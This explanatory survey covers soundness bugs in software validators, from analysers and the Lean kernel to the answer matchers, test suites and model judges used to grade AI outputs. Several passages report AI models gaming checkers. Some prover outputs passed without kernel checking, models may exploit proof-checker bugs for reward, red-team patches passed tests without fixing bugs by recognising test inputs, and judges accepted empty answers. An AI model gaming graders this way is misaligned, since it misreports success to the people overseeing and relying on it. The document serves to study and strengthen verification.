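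The researchers found ten distinct issues in four of the six analysers, including both false acceptances and false rejections. They reported nine to the developers, who confirmed all nine and fixed three within hours. Five of the analysers had taken part in the competition, which had not revealed any of these bugs. One reason may be that developers can tune a tool to a fixed set of benchmarks. SMACK, a former runner-up, replaced large numbers in a program with small ones to save time, so it could report that an assertion was safe when it could fail. Its developers confirmed the problem but kept the shortcut because it was intentional.

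Other disagreements concerned what the right verdict should be. Three analysers first passed the program through a compiler front end, which may assume a convenient value for a variable the programmer never set, and this can remove a possible failure before the analysis begins. Klinger and colleagues showed three such programs to 12 professional developers, and 10 of the 12 considered the program unsafe in each case. The front end is part of the analyser's trusted base, and here it changed the program the user had asked about.

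Donaldson's group also tested commercial *equivalence checkers*, which check whether a circuit design behaves the same as a program written in a C-like language. Companies rely on these checkers when they sign off hardware. The group's tool, Equifuzz, generates complicated designs that are equivalent to trivial ones by construction, so if a checker reports that they differ, it has made a false rejection. The checker's explanation often includes the wrong result it calculated, and in many cases the testers could then get it to "prove" that the design produces this result, which is a false acceptance. They found several bugs of both kinds in major products, and the vendors have since fixed them. Developers who dismiss false rejections as a nuisance may therefore be missing evidence of false acceptances.

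### Inputs that must fail

Tests that use only valid inputs can't reveal a missing rule, because valid inputs already obey it. This matters for toolchains that produce *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing private data. The toolchain translates a program into equations, and the person making the proof supplies a *witness*, a list of values for the inputs, intermediate steps and outputs. If the translation omits an equation, the witness for every correct computation still passes, but so do some false witnesses.

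In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) generated programs and ran each on two inputs that gave different outputs. They built a false witness from the input of one run and the output of the other. Because the programs are deterministic, no correct toolchain could accept this witness, whatever its intermediate values.

Combining the two runs carelessly would break many equations at once, and a rejection caused by any of them could hide the missing one. The researchers therefore made the runs diverge at a single place where possible, and tried several ways of mixing the intermediate values. In one toolchain, Noir, a library routine returned a point's coordinates and a flag marking a special case. The equations constrained the coordinates but didn't tie the flag to them. The developers fixed this by adding the missing constraint.

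The researchers found 13 bugs in four toolchains, including seven that could lead to false acceptances. They found six of those seven when a toolchain accepted a false witness. With the same testing budget, an older method that uses only valid executions revealed none of these false acceptances.

They also measured how reliably their method finds a bug that is known to be there. They took five fixed bugs that false witnesses had originally exposed and restored the vulnerable versions. For each bug they ran ten fresh searches of up to seven days on one processor core:

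| Bug | Searches that found it |
|---|---|
| Missing constraints in a Gnark curve operation | 10 of 10 |
| Weakened constraints in Noir | 10 of 10 |
| Unconstrained flag in Noir | 9 of 10 |
| Missing constraints in Corset | 1 of 10 |
| Sign error in Circom | 0 of 10 |

In 70 days of searching, the fuzzer did not find a known fault in the Circom toolchain. A clean result from a fuzzer is better than no test, but the assurance it gives depends heavily on whether the generator tends to produce the kind of input that exposes faults.

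### A proof checker inside the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, the core of the operating system. A built-in verifier first checks that they are safe, but it rejects some safe ones. For example, a program may write two records into an 800-byte buffer and limit the second to whatever space the first leaves. The verifier tracks the second record's starting point and length separately, and each could be as high as 800. It therefore calculates that the record might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

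A research system called BCF lets the user supply a proof that the program is safe after all, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel checks the proof. This follows the de Bruijn criterion, but anyone who can get a false proof past the checker can load an unsafe program into the kernel.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, built a replacement whose C code they proved correct with Lean. While describing the old checker mathematically, they discovered 13 bugs in it:

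- One caused certain proof steps to pass unchecked, with any equation accepted as their conclusion.
- Six were unsound rules.
- Four were missing checks on what a rule was applied to.
- Two were memory errors.

The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of the steps in the proofs for 361 real program files. One of the unsound rules was true of ordinary integers but false in computer arithmetic, where a product that is too large for its field wraps around, perhaps to a negative number. The researchers noticed this when their proof of the rule failed, and they repaired the rule by requiring a wide enough field. They also used the original rule to forge a proof that the old checker accepted for any claim.

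None of this showed up in ordinary use. On 1,588 real program files, the kernel gave the same verdicts with either checker, loading 1,226 files and rejecting 362. On a further 1,891 stored proofs, the only difference was that Keel accepted 16 valid ones that the old checker rejected. Comparing the two checkers on this material alone would have revealed no false acceptances.

Cai and colleagues also compared the two checkers on 64 million new proofs, made by altering existing ones. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The researchers credit the effort to formalise the checker with exposing the bugs, some of which fuzzing alone might have missed. They confirmed each bug with a failed proof, a forged certificate, a fuzzer input or a reading of the code.

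The proof that connects Keel's C code to its specification is more than 52,000 lines long, but users still have to trust the verifier's statement of what needs proving, the description of the kernel's own functions, the tool that prints the C code, and the compiler.

### What remains after a proof

The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that its translation preserves the meaning of programs, and testing showed where faults remained despite the proof. The testing tool Csmith had found hundreds of bugs in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM. In 2011 Csmith's developers, Yang and colleagues, reported that they had used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. In the proved part, they found none of the wrong translations they had found in every other compiler they tested. The faults they did find were in the front end, which the proof didn't yet cover, and in the description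 of one target processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern. They studied three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and whose developers had proved the central protocols correct. Over more than eight months they read the code and tested the systems with a fuzzer that disturbed the network and the file system. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols:

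| Location | Bugs | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not promise that a repeated request would take effect only once | Test the specification and prove properties of it |
| Verification tool | 3 | An interruption could cause the tool to pass an incorrect program | Make the tool fail closed |
| Interface between proved and unproved code | 11 | The proof assumed a reliable network, but the code used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages | Test the interface, or extend the proof to it |

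The interface code was typically only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. It is a good place to start testing a verified system because the proof's assumptions about the network and disk can turn out to be wrong there. The researchers built a toolkit to test it that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the toolkit after finding those bugs, so it may do less well on new ones.

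All three systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues looked mainly at source code and specifications, so they may have undercounted faults elsewhere in the trusted base. Their result still supports the use of proofs, because when they examined known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many in the protocols.

### A sound validator called wrongly

A faultless validator gives no protection if the application misuses it. In 2012 Georgiev and colleagues studied applications and middleware that misused certificate-checking libraries. Brubaker and colleagues describe the study as mainly about programs that failed to check properly that the host name in the certificate matched the site they were meant to reach. Without that check, an attacker can present a valid certificate for their own site. The library correctly accepts the certificate, and the program then treats the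 attacker's site as the intended one.

Some of the programmers had tried to switch the check on. In one payment library, the programmer had set the option for it to "true", but the option took a number, with 2 meaning the full check. The programming language silently converted "true" to 1, which left out the comparison. A safer library would make the full check the default and refuse any setting it didn't recognise. The programmer could also have found the mistake with a known-bad test, by connecting to a server whose valid certificate names a different site.

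Fuzzing the libraries wouldn't have exposed these mistakes, because the mistakes were in the applications. Brubaker and colleagues say that the two classes of fault overlap little. A company that relies on certificates therefore needs to test the finished application, even if the underlying library has passed millions of tests.

### Bug counts and failure rates

None of these experiments measures how often validators fail in service. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a tester finds depends on the tester's effort, the generator, and how many bugs earlier testers removed. One bug can also cause many wrong verdicts. The 208 discrepancies among the TLS libraries, for example, had 15 causes.

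A large number of tests doesn't solve this. Keel handled 64 million inputs without crashing, but the researchers made those inputs by altering existing proofs, and nobody knows how often users will submit anything similar. If the inputs had been a random sample of the proofs Keel will receive, the result would put its crash rate below about one in 21 million, with 95% confidence. The choice of inputs also mattered for the old checker, which made no false acceptances on the stored proofs but accepted the forged one whatever claim came with it.

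### Do these bugs matter in practice?

Donaldson accepts that there is a strong case for treating verification tools as critical software, but says he is "not fully sold" on the dangers of bugs in them. Participants at a 2025 seminar on testing such tools debated those dangers.

A reasonable argument supports this doubt. A false acceptance does harm only if the artefact is wrong in a way that the checker misses. If one artefact in 100 is wrong and the checker misses 1% of those, only one in 10,000 is both wrong and accepted. An engineer might reduce the total risk more by writing a better specification than by looking for bugs in the checker.

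Some of the results fit this argument. No real certificate triggered the GnuTLS fault, and the old Linux checker did not wrongly accept any of the stored proofs. Corset's developers confirmed a soundness bug in their zero-knowledge toolchain but gave it low priority because nobody used the affected part in production.

However, the argument holds only if errors in the artefact are accidents and nobody is looking for an exploitable error in the checker. For systems that face attackers, the evidence is strongly against it. The forged proofs worked on a running kernel, and one of the Noir bugs earned its finders a $70,000 bounty. A large bounty makes sense because false zero-knowledge proofs could let someone withdraw money without permission.

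Hardware equivalence checkers fall somewhere in between. An engineer has no reason to deceive the tool, so the chance that a design error coincides with a bug in the checker may well be small. But an error the checker misses may end up in a manufactured chip, where it is expensive to correct.

Donaldson expects language models to supply many candidate proofs, which nobody will need to trust "as long as the checker does its job". People who keep generating candidates until one passes are also searching, intentionally or not, for soundness bugs in the checker. A fault that would almost never matter for proofs written by careful people could matter a lot here, especially if training rewards a model for each proof the checker accepts.

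## Proof checkers faced with AI-written proofs

People who generate proofs by the thousand and keep the ones that pass probably use Lean. The citation for a 2025 software award, quoted in Lean's slides of June 2026, called it "the de facto choice for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning". Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, by a count of their release notes, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs: six in the kernel, one in the module system and one in the runtime, the supporting software that the kernel runs on. AI models helped find at least five of them.

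### From source text to accepted theorem

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, called a proof term. Users usually write short commands called tactics, which Lean's front end runs to build the term. To prove that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, for example, a user can write a single word that starts a search. The kernel then computes the resulting term's type and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement.

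In Lean, a separate command lists the axioms behind a proof, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. The list shows whether the author left a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or assumed the result as an axiom. It also shows an extra axiom when a proof relies on the output of compiled code instead of a calculation checked by the kernel. The kernel accepts proofs that use any of these, so a person or another program has to check the list.

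Other programs can repeat the kernel's check. lean4checker reruns the same kernel on the compiled file. Chris Bailey's nanoda is a separate kernel written in Rust. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes another, written in Lean itself. It could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but ran 20–50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro also proved parts of it correct, although no proof inside Lean can show that Lean's logic is consistent.

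| Layer | What it establishes | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | The source text produces a statement and a proof term | Any code in the file or its imports, which runs during this step |
| Kernel | The term proves the formal statement | Its own code, the runtime, the arithmetic library and the hardware |
| Axiom audit | The proof uses only the axioms listed | The process that prints the list, and a reader who knows which axioms are acceptable |
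| lean4checker | The compiled theorems pass the kernel in a fresh run | The same kernel, and the structure of the compiled files |
| nanoda | A separately written kernel also accepts the proof | Its own code, the program that exports the proof, and Lean's logic |

The front end needs the most caution when the author is untrusted, because Lean lets users write their own tactics and notation. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), signed by Max and Thomas, explains that such code can change what the word "theorem" does in a file, or tamper with the Lean installation on disk.

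### The faults in order

In 2025, Lean appeared to accept some proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write proofs, even though Lean's kernel had never verified them. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, one tactic could report success without producing a verified theorem or triggering the usual warning about an unfinished proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports at least three such proofs, one on the miniF2F benchmark and two on PutnamBench. The failure was in coverage rather than in the kernel's checking, because these theorems never reached the kernel. The model need not have intended to cheat, since keeping whichever proofs pass is enough to expose gaps like this one.

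The faults of July 2026 were in the kernel itself. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July in version 4.32.1. The kernel lacked a check on one kind of declaration, so a malicious program could make it accept a proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. Anyone with a proof of False can prove any statement. According to the release notes for 4.32.1, the malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to fake a result.

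Version 4.32.2 followed on 28 July and fixed the fault behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, repaired several more faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three, which he had found using the company's internal models. The notes for version 4.34.0, from 14 September, present these among that release's highlights, but version 4.33.1 had already fixed all three on 21 August:

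- **Equality cache.** The kernel stored pairs of expressions it had found equal and chained them together. Its equality test can miss true equalities, so the chained answer sometimes differed from the direct one, and a verdict could depend on which questions came earlier.
- **Classification.** When the kernel couldn't tell whether an expression was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the expression. That answer switched off a later safeguard, so the check failed open.
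- **Runtime.** A counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 GB free.

Version 4.33.1 also began to require a recent release of GMP, the library that handles Lean's arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in older releases could produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux builds had used an older release. Someone could have read the whole kernel without finding this problem or the runtime fault.

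In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces it to a text-handling function whose compiled code and logical definition gave different answers, which is enough to derive a contradiction. The company's staff had found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review. The kernel worked correctly. A proof can use compiled code only by adding an axiom, and the audit listed that axiom, although the editor marked the theorem with a tick.

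### The false disproof of Collatz

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

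In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained what had happened. When the kernel processed one kind of data type, it dropped some of the type's arguments before checking them. The front end checks these arguments, but a program can bypass it and pass a definition directly to the kernel. nanoda checked them too, but the old copy had an unrelated fault that made it accept a certain kind of malformed expression. Kumar's proof had such an expression in the place that the official kernel skipped.

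On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. According to Max and Thomas, Kumar had used the bug deliberately, as part of the launch of a company built on a different, formally verified checker, and anyone who reviewed his proof could find the trick.

It was claimed in March 2026 that some independent kernel had caught every earlier soundness bug in Lean. The Collatz case doesn't quite refute this, because nanoda's developer had fixed its fault about a week before Gopinathan's report. Anyone who ran the current version of nanoda on the day Kumar published should have seen the two kernels disagree. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works but that users need current versions of both kernels.

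The classification fault is harder to reconcile with the March claim, because nanoda also accepted that false proof. Lean's developers believe that Carneiro's lean4lean doesn't have the fault, but that is weaker evidence than a record of lean4lean rejecting the proof. In the Collatz case, the kernel fault affected lean4lean, which ports its treatment of these data types from the official code, but not the current version of nanoda. Even if every bug is caught by at least one kernel, a user who runs only one extra kernel may have picked one that misses it.

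*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) attributes nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof to "shared architectural blind spots". That phrase would suit the classification fault, but according to de Moura the two programs failed on the Collatz proof for unrelated reasons. Unrelated faults are in some ways more worrying. Separately written code protects well against accidents, because few honest proofs would trigger two different faults at once. It protects less well against someone who can study both programs and construct a proof that exploits weaknesses in each.

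A published fix can help such a person by showing where older copies are weak. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. A record that a proof "passed nanoda" therefore means little without the version and the date.

Existing tests had given little warning. In June 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on good and bad proofs, listed results for an experimental variant of nanoda. The variant rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 good ones. Within about two months, people had found two soundness bugs in nanoda itself. A collection of known bad proofs mostly covers mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

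### Checkers for untrusted proofs

In May 2025, Jason Rute, who works on AI theorem proving, used Lean's discussion forum to set out requirements for a stricter kind of checker. Rute's requirements allow the checker to reject a few good proofs that it can't handle, but never to accept a bad one. Comparator, maintained by the organisation that develops Lean, and SafeVerify, an older independent tool, are both designed for this job.

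Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used Comparator to judge five AI models on 68 open problems, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It works as follows:

1. The tester supplies a trusted file containing the statement. The AI system hands over only source text, so any changes it made to its own copy of Lean have no effect.
2. Comparator compiles the two files separately in a sandbox that restricts what their code can write to.
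3. It exports the statements and proof terms to a data file that contains no executable code.
4. Outside the sandbox, it requires the submitted theorem, and every definition that the theorem's statement depends on, to be identical to the trusted version.
5. It rejects any axiom that isn't on a permitted list, normally the three standard ones.
6. It replays the entire submission through the kernel.

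SafeVerify also compares the submission with a trusted statement, limits the axioms and replays the proof, but it reads Lean's compiled files instead of a plain export. It is adapted from lean4checker, which, according to Lean's manual, doesn't validate the format of those files, so an attacker might craft a malformed one. SafeVerify may share that weakness. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a test on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, compiled proofs in one container and judged them in another, which limits what hostile code can reach.

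Adamczewski also ran both tools on the proofs that one model, Claude Opus 4.8, had submitted. SafeVerify accepted proofs of 147 conjectures, and Comparator accepted proofs of 144. Comparator did not accept five that SafeVerify had accepted, because the formal statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The comparison couldn't have exposed a fault in the kernel, because both tools replay proofs through the same kernel.

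Comparator would have stopped some of the recent faults but not others. In this table, "probably" marks an inference from its design.

| Fault | Would Comparator have stopped it? | Separate kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic that skipped the kernel (before 4.20.0) | Probably | Not needed |
| Missing check on a declaration (22 July) | Yes | Not needed |
| Dropped arguments, used for Collatz (28 July) | No | Current nanoda rejects the proof; lean4lean had the fault |
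| Misjudged level of a type (10 August) | No | nanoda catches it |
| Equality cache (21 August) | Probably not | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| Classification (21 August) | Probably not | nanoda had the fault; lean4lean is believed free of it |
| Memory corruption in the runtime (21 August) | Probably not | nanoda was unaffected |
| Compiled code at odds with its definition (September) | Yes, through the axiom list | Not needed |

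Ammanamanchi and colleagues disagree with the first row, writing that Comparator doesn't address the fault behind the DeepSeek proofs. But a theorem that the kernel never verified should fail when Comparator replays it, and Adamczewski and Bloom say the replay protects against faulty tactics. Adamczewski and Bloom's account fits Comparator's design better, and running the three proofs through Comparator would settle the disagreement.

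The faults that got past Comparator were mainly in the kernel, the one component whose results it doesn't double-check. Comparator can also run a second kernel, nanoda, but this is optional and turned off in the sample configuration in its instructions, so anyone who copied the sample was relying on a single kernel. According to a June 2026 copy of the instructions, nobody had independently tested Comparator's resistance to malicious input. Adamczewski and Bloom call an accepted proof definitive, but they list the kernel among the things that must still be trusted, so their claim is only as reliable as the kernel version they used.

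### Proofs of the wrong statement

None of these repairs helps if the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. Comparator guarantees that the AI system proved the trusted statement, but a person, or increasingly another AI system, has to write that statement.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 were confirmed mechanically, for example by values for which the supposed theorem is false or by a proof that its assumptions contradict each other. The other findings are warnings that need a person's judgement. Many of the collections are copies of one another, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

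Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A statement such as "if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b*" is therefore true for integers but false for natural numbers, for example when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Other errors come from translation. The formal version of one textbook exercise omitted the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Another problem asked for an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version included only the inequality. A third had contradictory assumptions, so a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

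The auditors found that such defects could raise or lower a model's score. A weakened statement is easier to prove, and no model can prove a false one. Fixing the kernel wouldn't change either result. The remedy is to have someone who understands the mathematics read the statement and its definitions, with automatic checks for the mechanical traps. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, did this for the 18 statements in the Erdős test that software had translated. Adamczewski took the 492 sequence conjectures as he found them and expects some to be wrong. He argues that they are still useful for comparing models, since a faulty statement is unlikely to favour one model strongly over another.

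Large releases make this reading difficult. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, and DeMillo and Lipton report that Lean had verified 162 of them. Kang and Kim point out that the catalogue of formal versions lists its review status as "unchecked".

When the work is honest, a faulty statement is probably the greater danger because it can arise by accident, whereas Lean's developers describe the three OpenAI faults as needing deliberately constructed input. When the author is untrusted, kernel faults matter too, and auditing the statement can't reveal them.

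### Did the small kernel fail?

DeMillo and Lipton have argued since 1979, when they wrote with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, criticising and reusing it. They cite what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" as evidence that machine checking only hides the need for trust. They predict that most flaws will go undetected in the growing volume of machine-written proofs, and that one false lemma in a shared library could undermine everything built on it.

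The summer's events refute the strongest claims made for Lean, including the one on its home page, quoted by DeMillo and Lipton, that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". The events don't show that most flaws go undetected, and DeMillo and Lipton offer no measurement of that. Lawrence Paulson, a creator of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, noted in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

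On the more favourable reading, open testing worked, because outsiders could inspect the code, show that it was wrong and get it repaired quickly. After the Trail of Bits report, Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem in about three hours and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. They also added safeguards beyond the reported faults. The kernel now checks certain rules that it generates itself and previously used without checking. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, wrote a tool that translates complicated data types into simpler ones for separate checking, and it catches both known exploits of the equality cache.

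But repair times don't include the time before a fault is reported. The Trail of Bits fault was in every stable version of Lean 4 up to 4.33.1, and the first of those dates from September 2023, so the fault went unreported for about three years. Faults were also still turning up in late August. Version 4.33.0 contained a long list of kernel fixes, and only 11 days later the developers needed to fix three more routes to a proof of False.

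Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year of their September 2026 post, someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result that passes Comparator. For Max to win, at least two experienced Lean programmers must also spend some time looking at the proof, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. Thomas expects more soundness bugs but thinks reviewers will spot the flaw. Comparator's exported file contains no code that could interfere with an inspection, and malformed definitions tend to behave oddly when people examine them in other ways. The definition behind the Collatz disproof, for example, causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary source text.

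Thomas's argument depends on someone examining the proof. The Collatz disproof attracted readers because it claimed to settle a famous problem. A false lemma deep in a project like Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits puts at 13 million lines, might attract none. Thomas himself worries about small exploits inside very large proofs.

Training is an even harder case, because a model may earn a reward for each accepted proof and nobody reads most of the proofs. Max notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff found all the bugs they reported by looking for them, or whether some surfaced because a model was exploiting them for reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available verification to decide rewards. With current tools, that would mean checking every proof with an up-to-date Comparator, with nanoda switched on, before rewarding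 it.

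## Experiments on the checkers that grade AI outputs

Rewarding a model for each proof that Lean accepts is one form of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which AI developers use mainly to improve models at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to the same problem. A validator, or grader, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training software then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. This repeats for hundreds of steps, usually without anyone reading the answers. If the grader rewards a wrong answer, the model may therefore learn to make the same mistake on later problems.

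*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of graders' errors. Most graders are one of three kinds. An answer matcher compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. A test suite runs the program that the model wrote and checks what it does. The review puts the proof assistant Lean in this group because it also runs what the model wrote. A model judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is right. Developers use the same graders to train models and to calculate benchmark scores, so errors can distort both the training and the measurement of its results.

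### Answer matchers

An answer matcher has to recognise that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested how well four common configurations do this. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection of a rewritten answer was a false rejection and nobody had to judge it by hand.

| Grader | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
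|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| math-verify library, default setting | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| math-verify library, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The second grader never rejected a correct answer that it could parse. It failed only on answers it couldn't parse, and that problem needs a different fix from a faulty comparison. A training program that treats "no verdict" as a reward of 0 would hide the difference between the two.

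The range from 53.8% to 95.2% somewhat overstates how much the graders differ. Xin tested each grader only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle, so the number of rewritten answers per grader varied from 22,953 to 31,266. Xin also created 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare notation. When only answers from existing datasets are counted, the graders accepted between 57.5% and 88.3%.

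Most of the false rejections had trivial causes. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of math-verify's default setting, which could reject a correct answer because it ended with a full stop. Developers can fix this by removing such characters before comparing answers. The two math-verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers, so a model's benchmark score can depend on a setting that papers rarely report.

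These rates don't show how often a grader rejects correct answers in training, because models don't produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions. Gupta and Joshi report average false rejection rates (α) between 7% and 14% for rule-based matchers on real mathematical answers. On general science questions, where a correct answer can take many forms, α was between 42% and 65%.

Xin also cites a false-rejection rate near 38% from earlier work, but that figure is the share of rejections that were mistakes, whereas α is the share of correct answers that the grader rejected. The figure comes from an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. For example, a grader that rejects 100 of 1,000 correct answers and all of 160 wrong ones has an α of 10%, even though 38.5% of its rejections are mistakes.

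Answer matchers make fewer false acceptances, though Xin found one systematic case. The second grader in the table allowed a small percentage difference between numbers, and for large enough whole numbers, an error of one fell within that margin. The grader therefore accepted every off-by-one answer above a certain size and none below it, which averaged to 16%. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the fault.

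### Test suites

Test suites are more prone to false acceptances, because they try a program on only some of its possible inputs. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a bug report from a real software project and runs tests on the model's patch. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 49 of these tasks and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The model could see the bug report, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the project's own fix.

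A patch passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, so Gupta and Joshi's review reports that 28.5% of tasks accept a known-incorrect patch. Rajan has since revised the figure to 22.4%, or 11 tasks, because the only patches that passed on the other three were in effect the correct fix. Rajan found this by comparing the passing patches with the project's fix and running those that differed on a set of test inputs.

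Even 22.4% isn't quite the share of tasks that accept a wrong patch, since a patch can behave differently from the official fix and still be a reasonable solution. If a task counts only when the difference appears on an input that the bug report describes, the share is 8.2%. The choice of attacker matters too:

| Attacker | Any difference from the fix | Difference on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
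| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the excerpt from the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The conditions in the last row are closest to those of a model in training, which doesn't normally see the reference solution. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten.

Wrong patches also pass tests when nobody has asked a model to write them. Rajan examined 873 patches that the developers of the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B had used as training data because they passed the tests. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix on an input that the bug report described. A model that reviewed the patches that differed judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and a second model's review gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE,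 a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, which is a lower bound. No person checked any of these labels. Still, the share of tasks that a determined attacker can pass dishonestly is a poor estimate of the share of ordinary passes that are wrong.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Rajan reports that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 138 tasks weren't a random sample, but the flawed ones alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken. Developers had been using both benchmarks to compare their best models.

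Repairing such a benchmark takes a lot of work and doesn't remove every weakness. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of them. Some of these patches recognised the inputs used in the tests and gave the right result only for those. A remedy is to add tests with different inputs and confirm that the reference solution passes them.

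### Model judges

A model judge can recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar format, and it can grade work that has no single reference answer. It also tends to accept too much. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi give these rates, which they attribute to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*:

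| Grader | False acceptance (β) | False rejection (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |

In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the judge AceMath-7B-RM erred in the opposite direction, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

Many judges' errors are also exploitable. Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that contained no solution, only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. On average, one judge based on Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, while a stronger OpenAI model accepted 6%. Larger judges didn't consistently accept fewer of these responses.

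Cai and colleagues trained four small models with either rule-based rewards or a model judge, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with rule-based rewards, but only to 29.6% with the judge. For Llama-3.2-3B, rule-based rewards raised the average from 12.6% to 15.9%, and the judge lowered it to 8.7%. In all four cases, replacing the rules with a judge to avoid false rejections would have produced a worse model.

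### How random errors weaken the training signal

Suppose a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, and otherwise occur at random. A correct answer then passes with probability 1 − α, so its average reward is 1 − α. A wrong answer passes with probability β, so its average reward is β. The model learns from the difference between the two:

*J* = (1 − α) − β = 1 − α − β

With a perfect grader, *J* is 1. Cai and colleagues write the same result as an equation for the average reward of any answer, where *r* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

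average reward = β + *J* × *r*

Training compares each answer with the average of its group. The constant β raises every answer's reward equally, so it drops out of the comparison and only the factor *J* remains. (Some training methods also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which changes the factor somewhat.)

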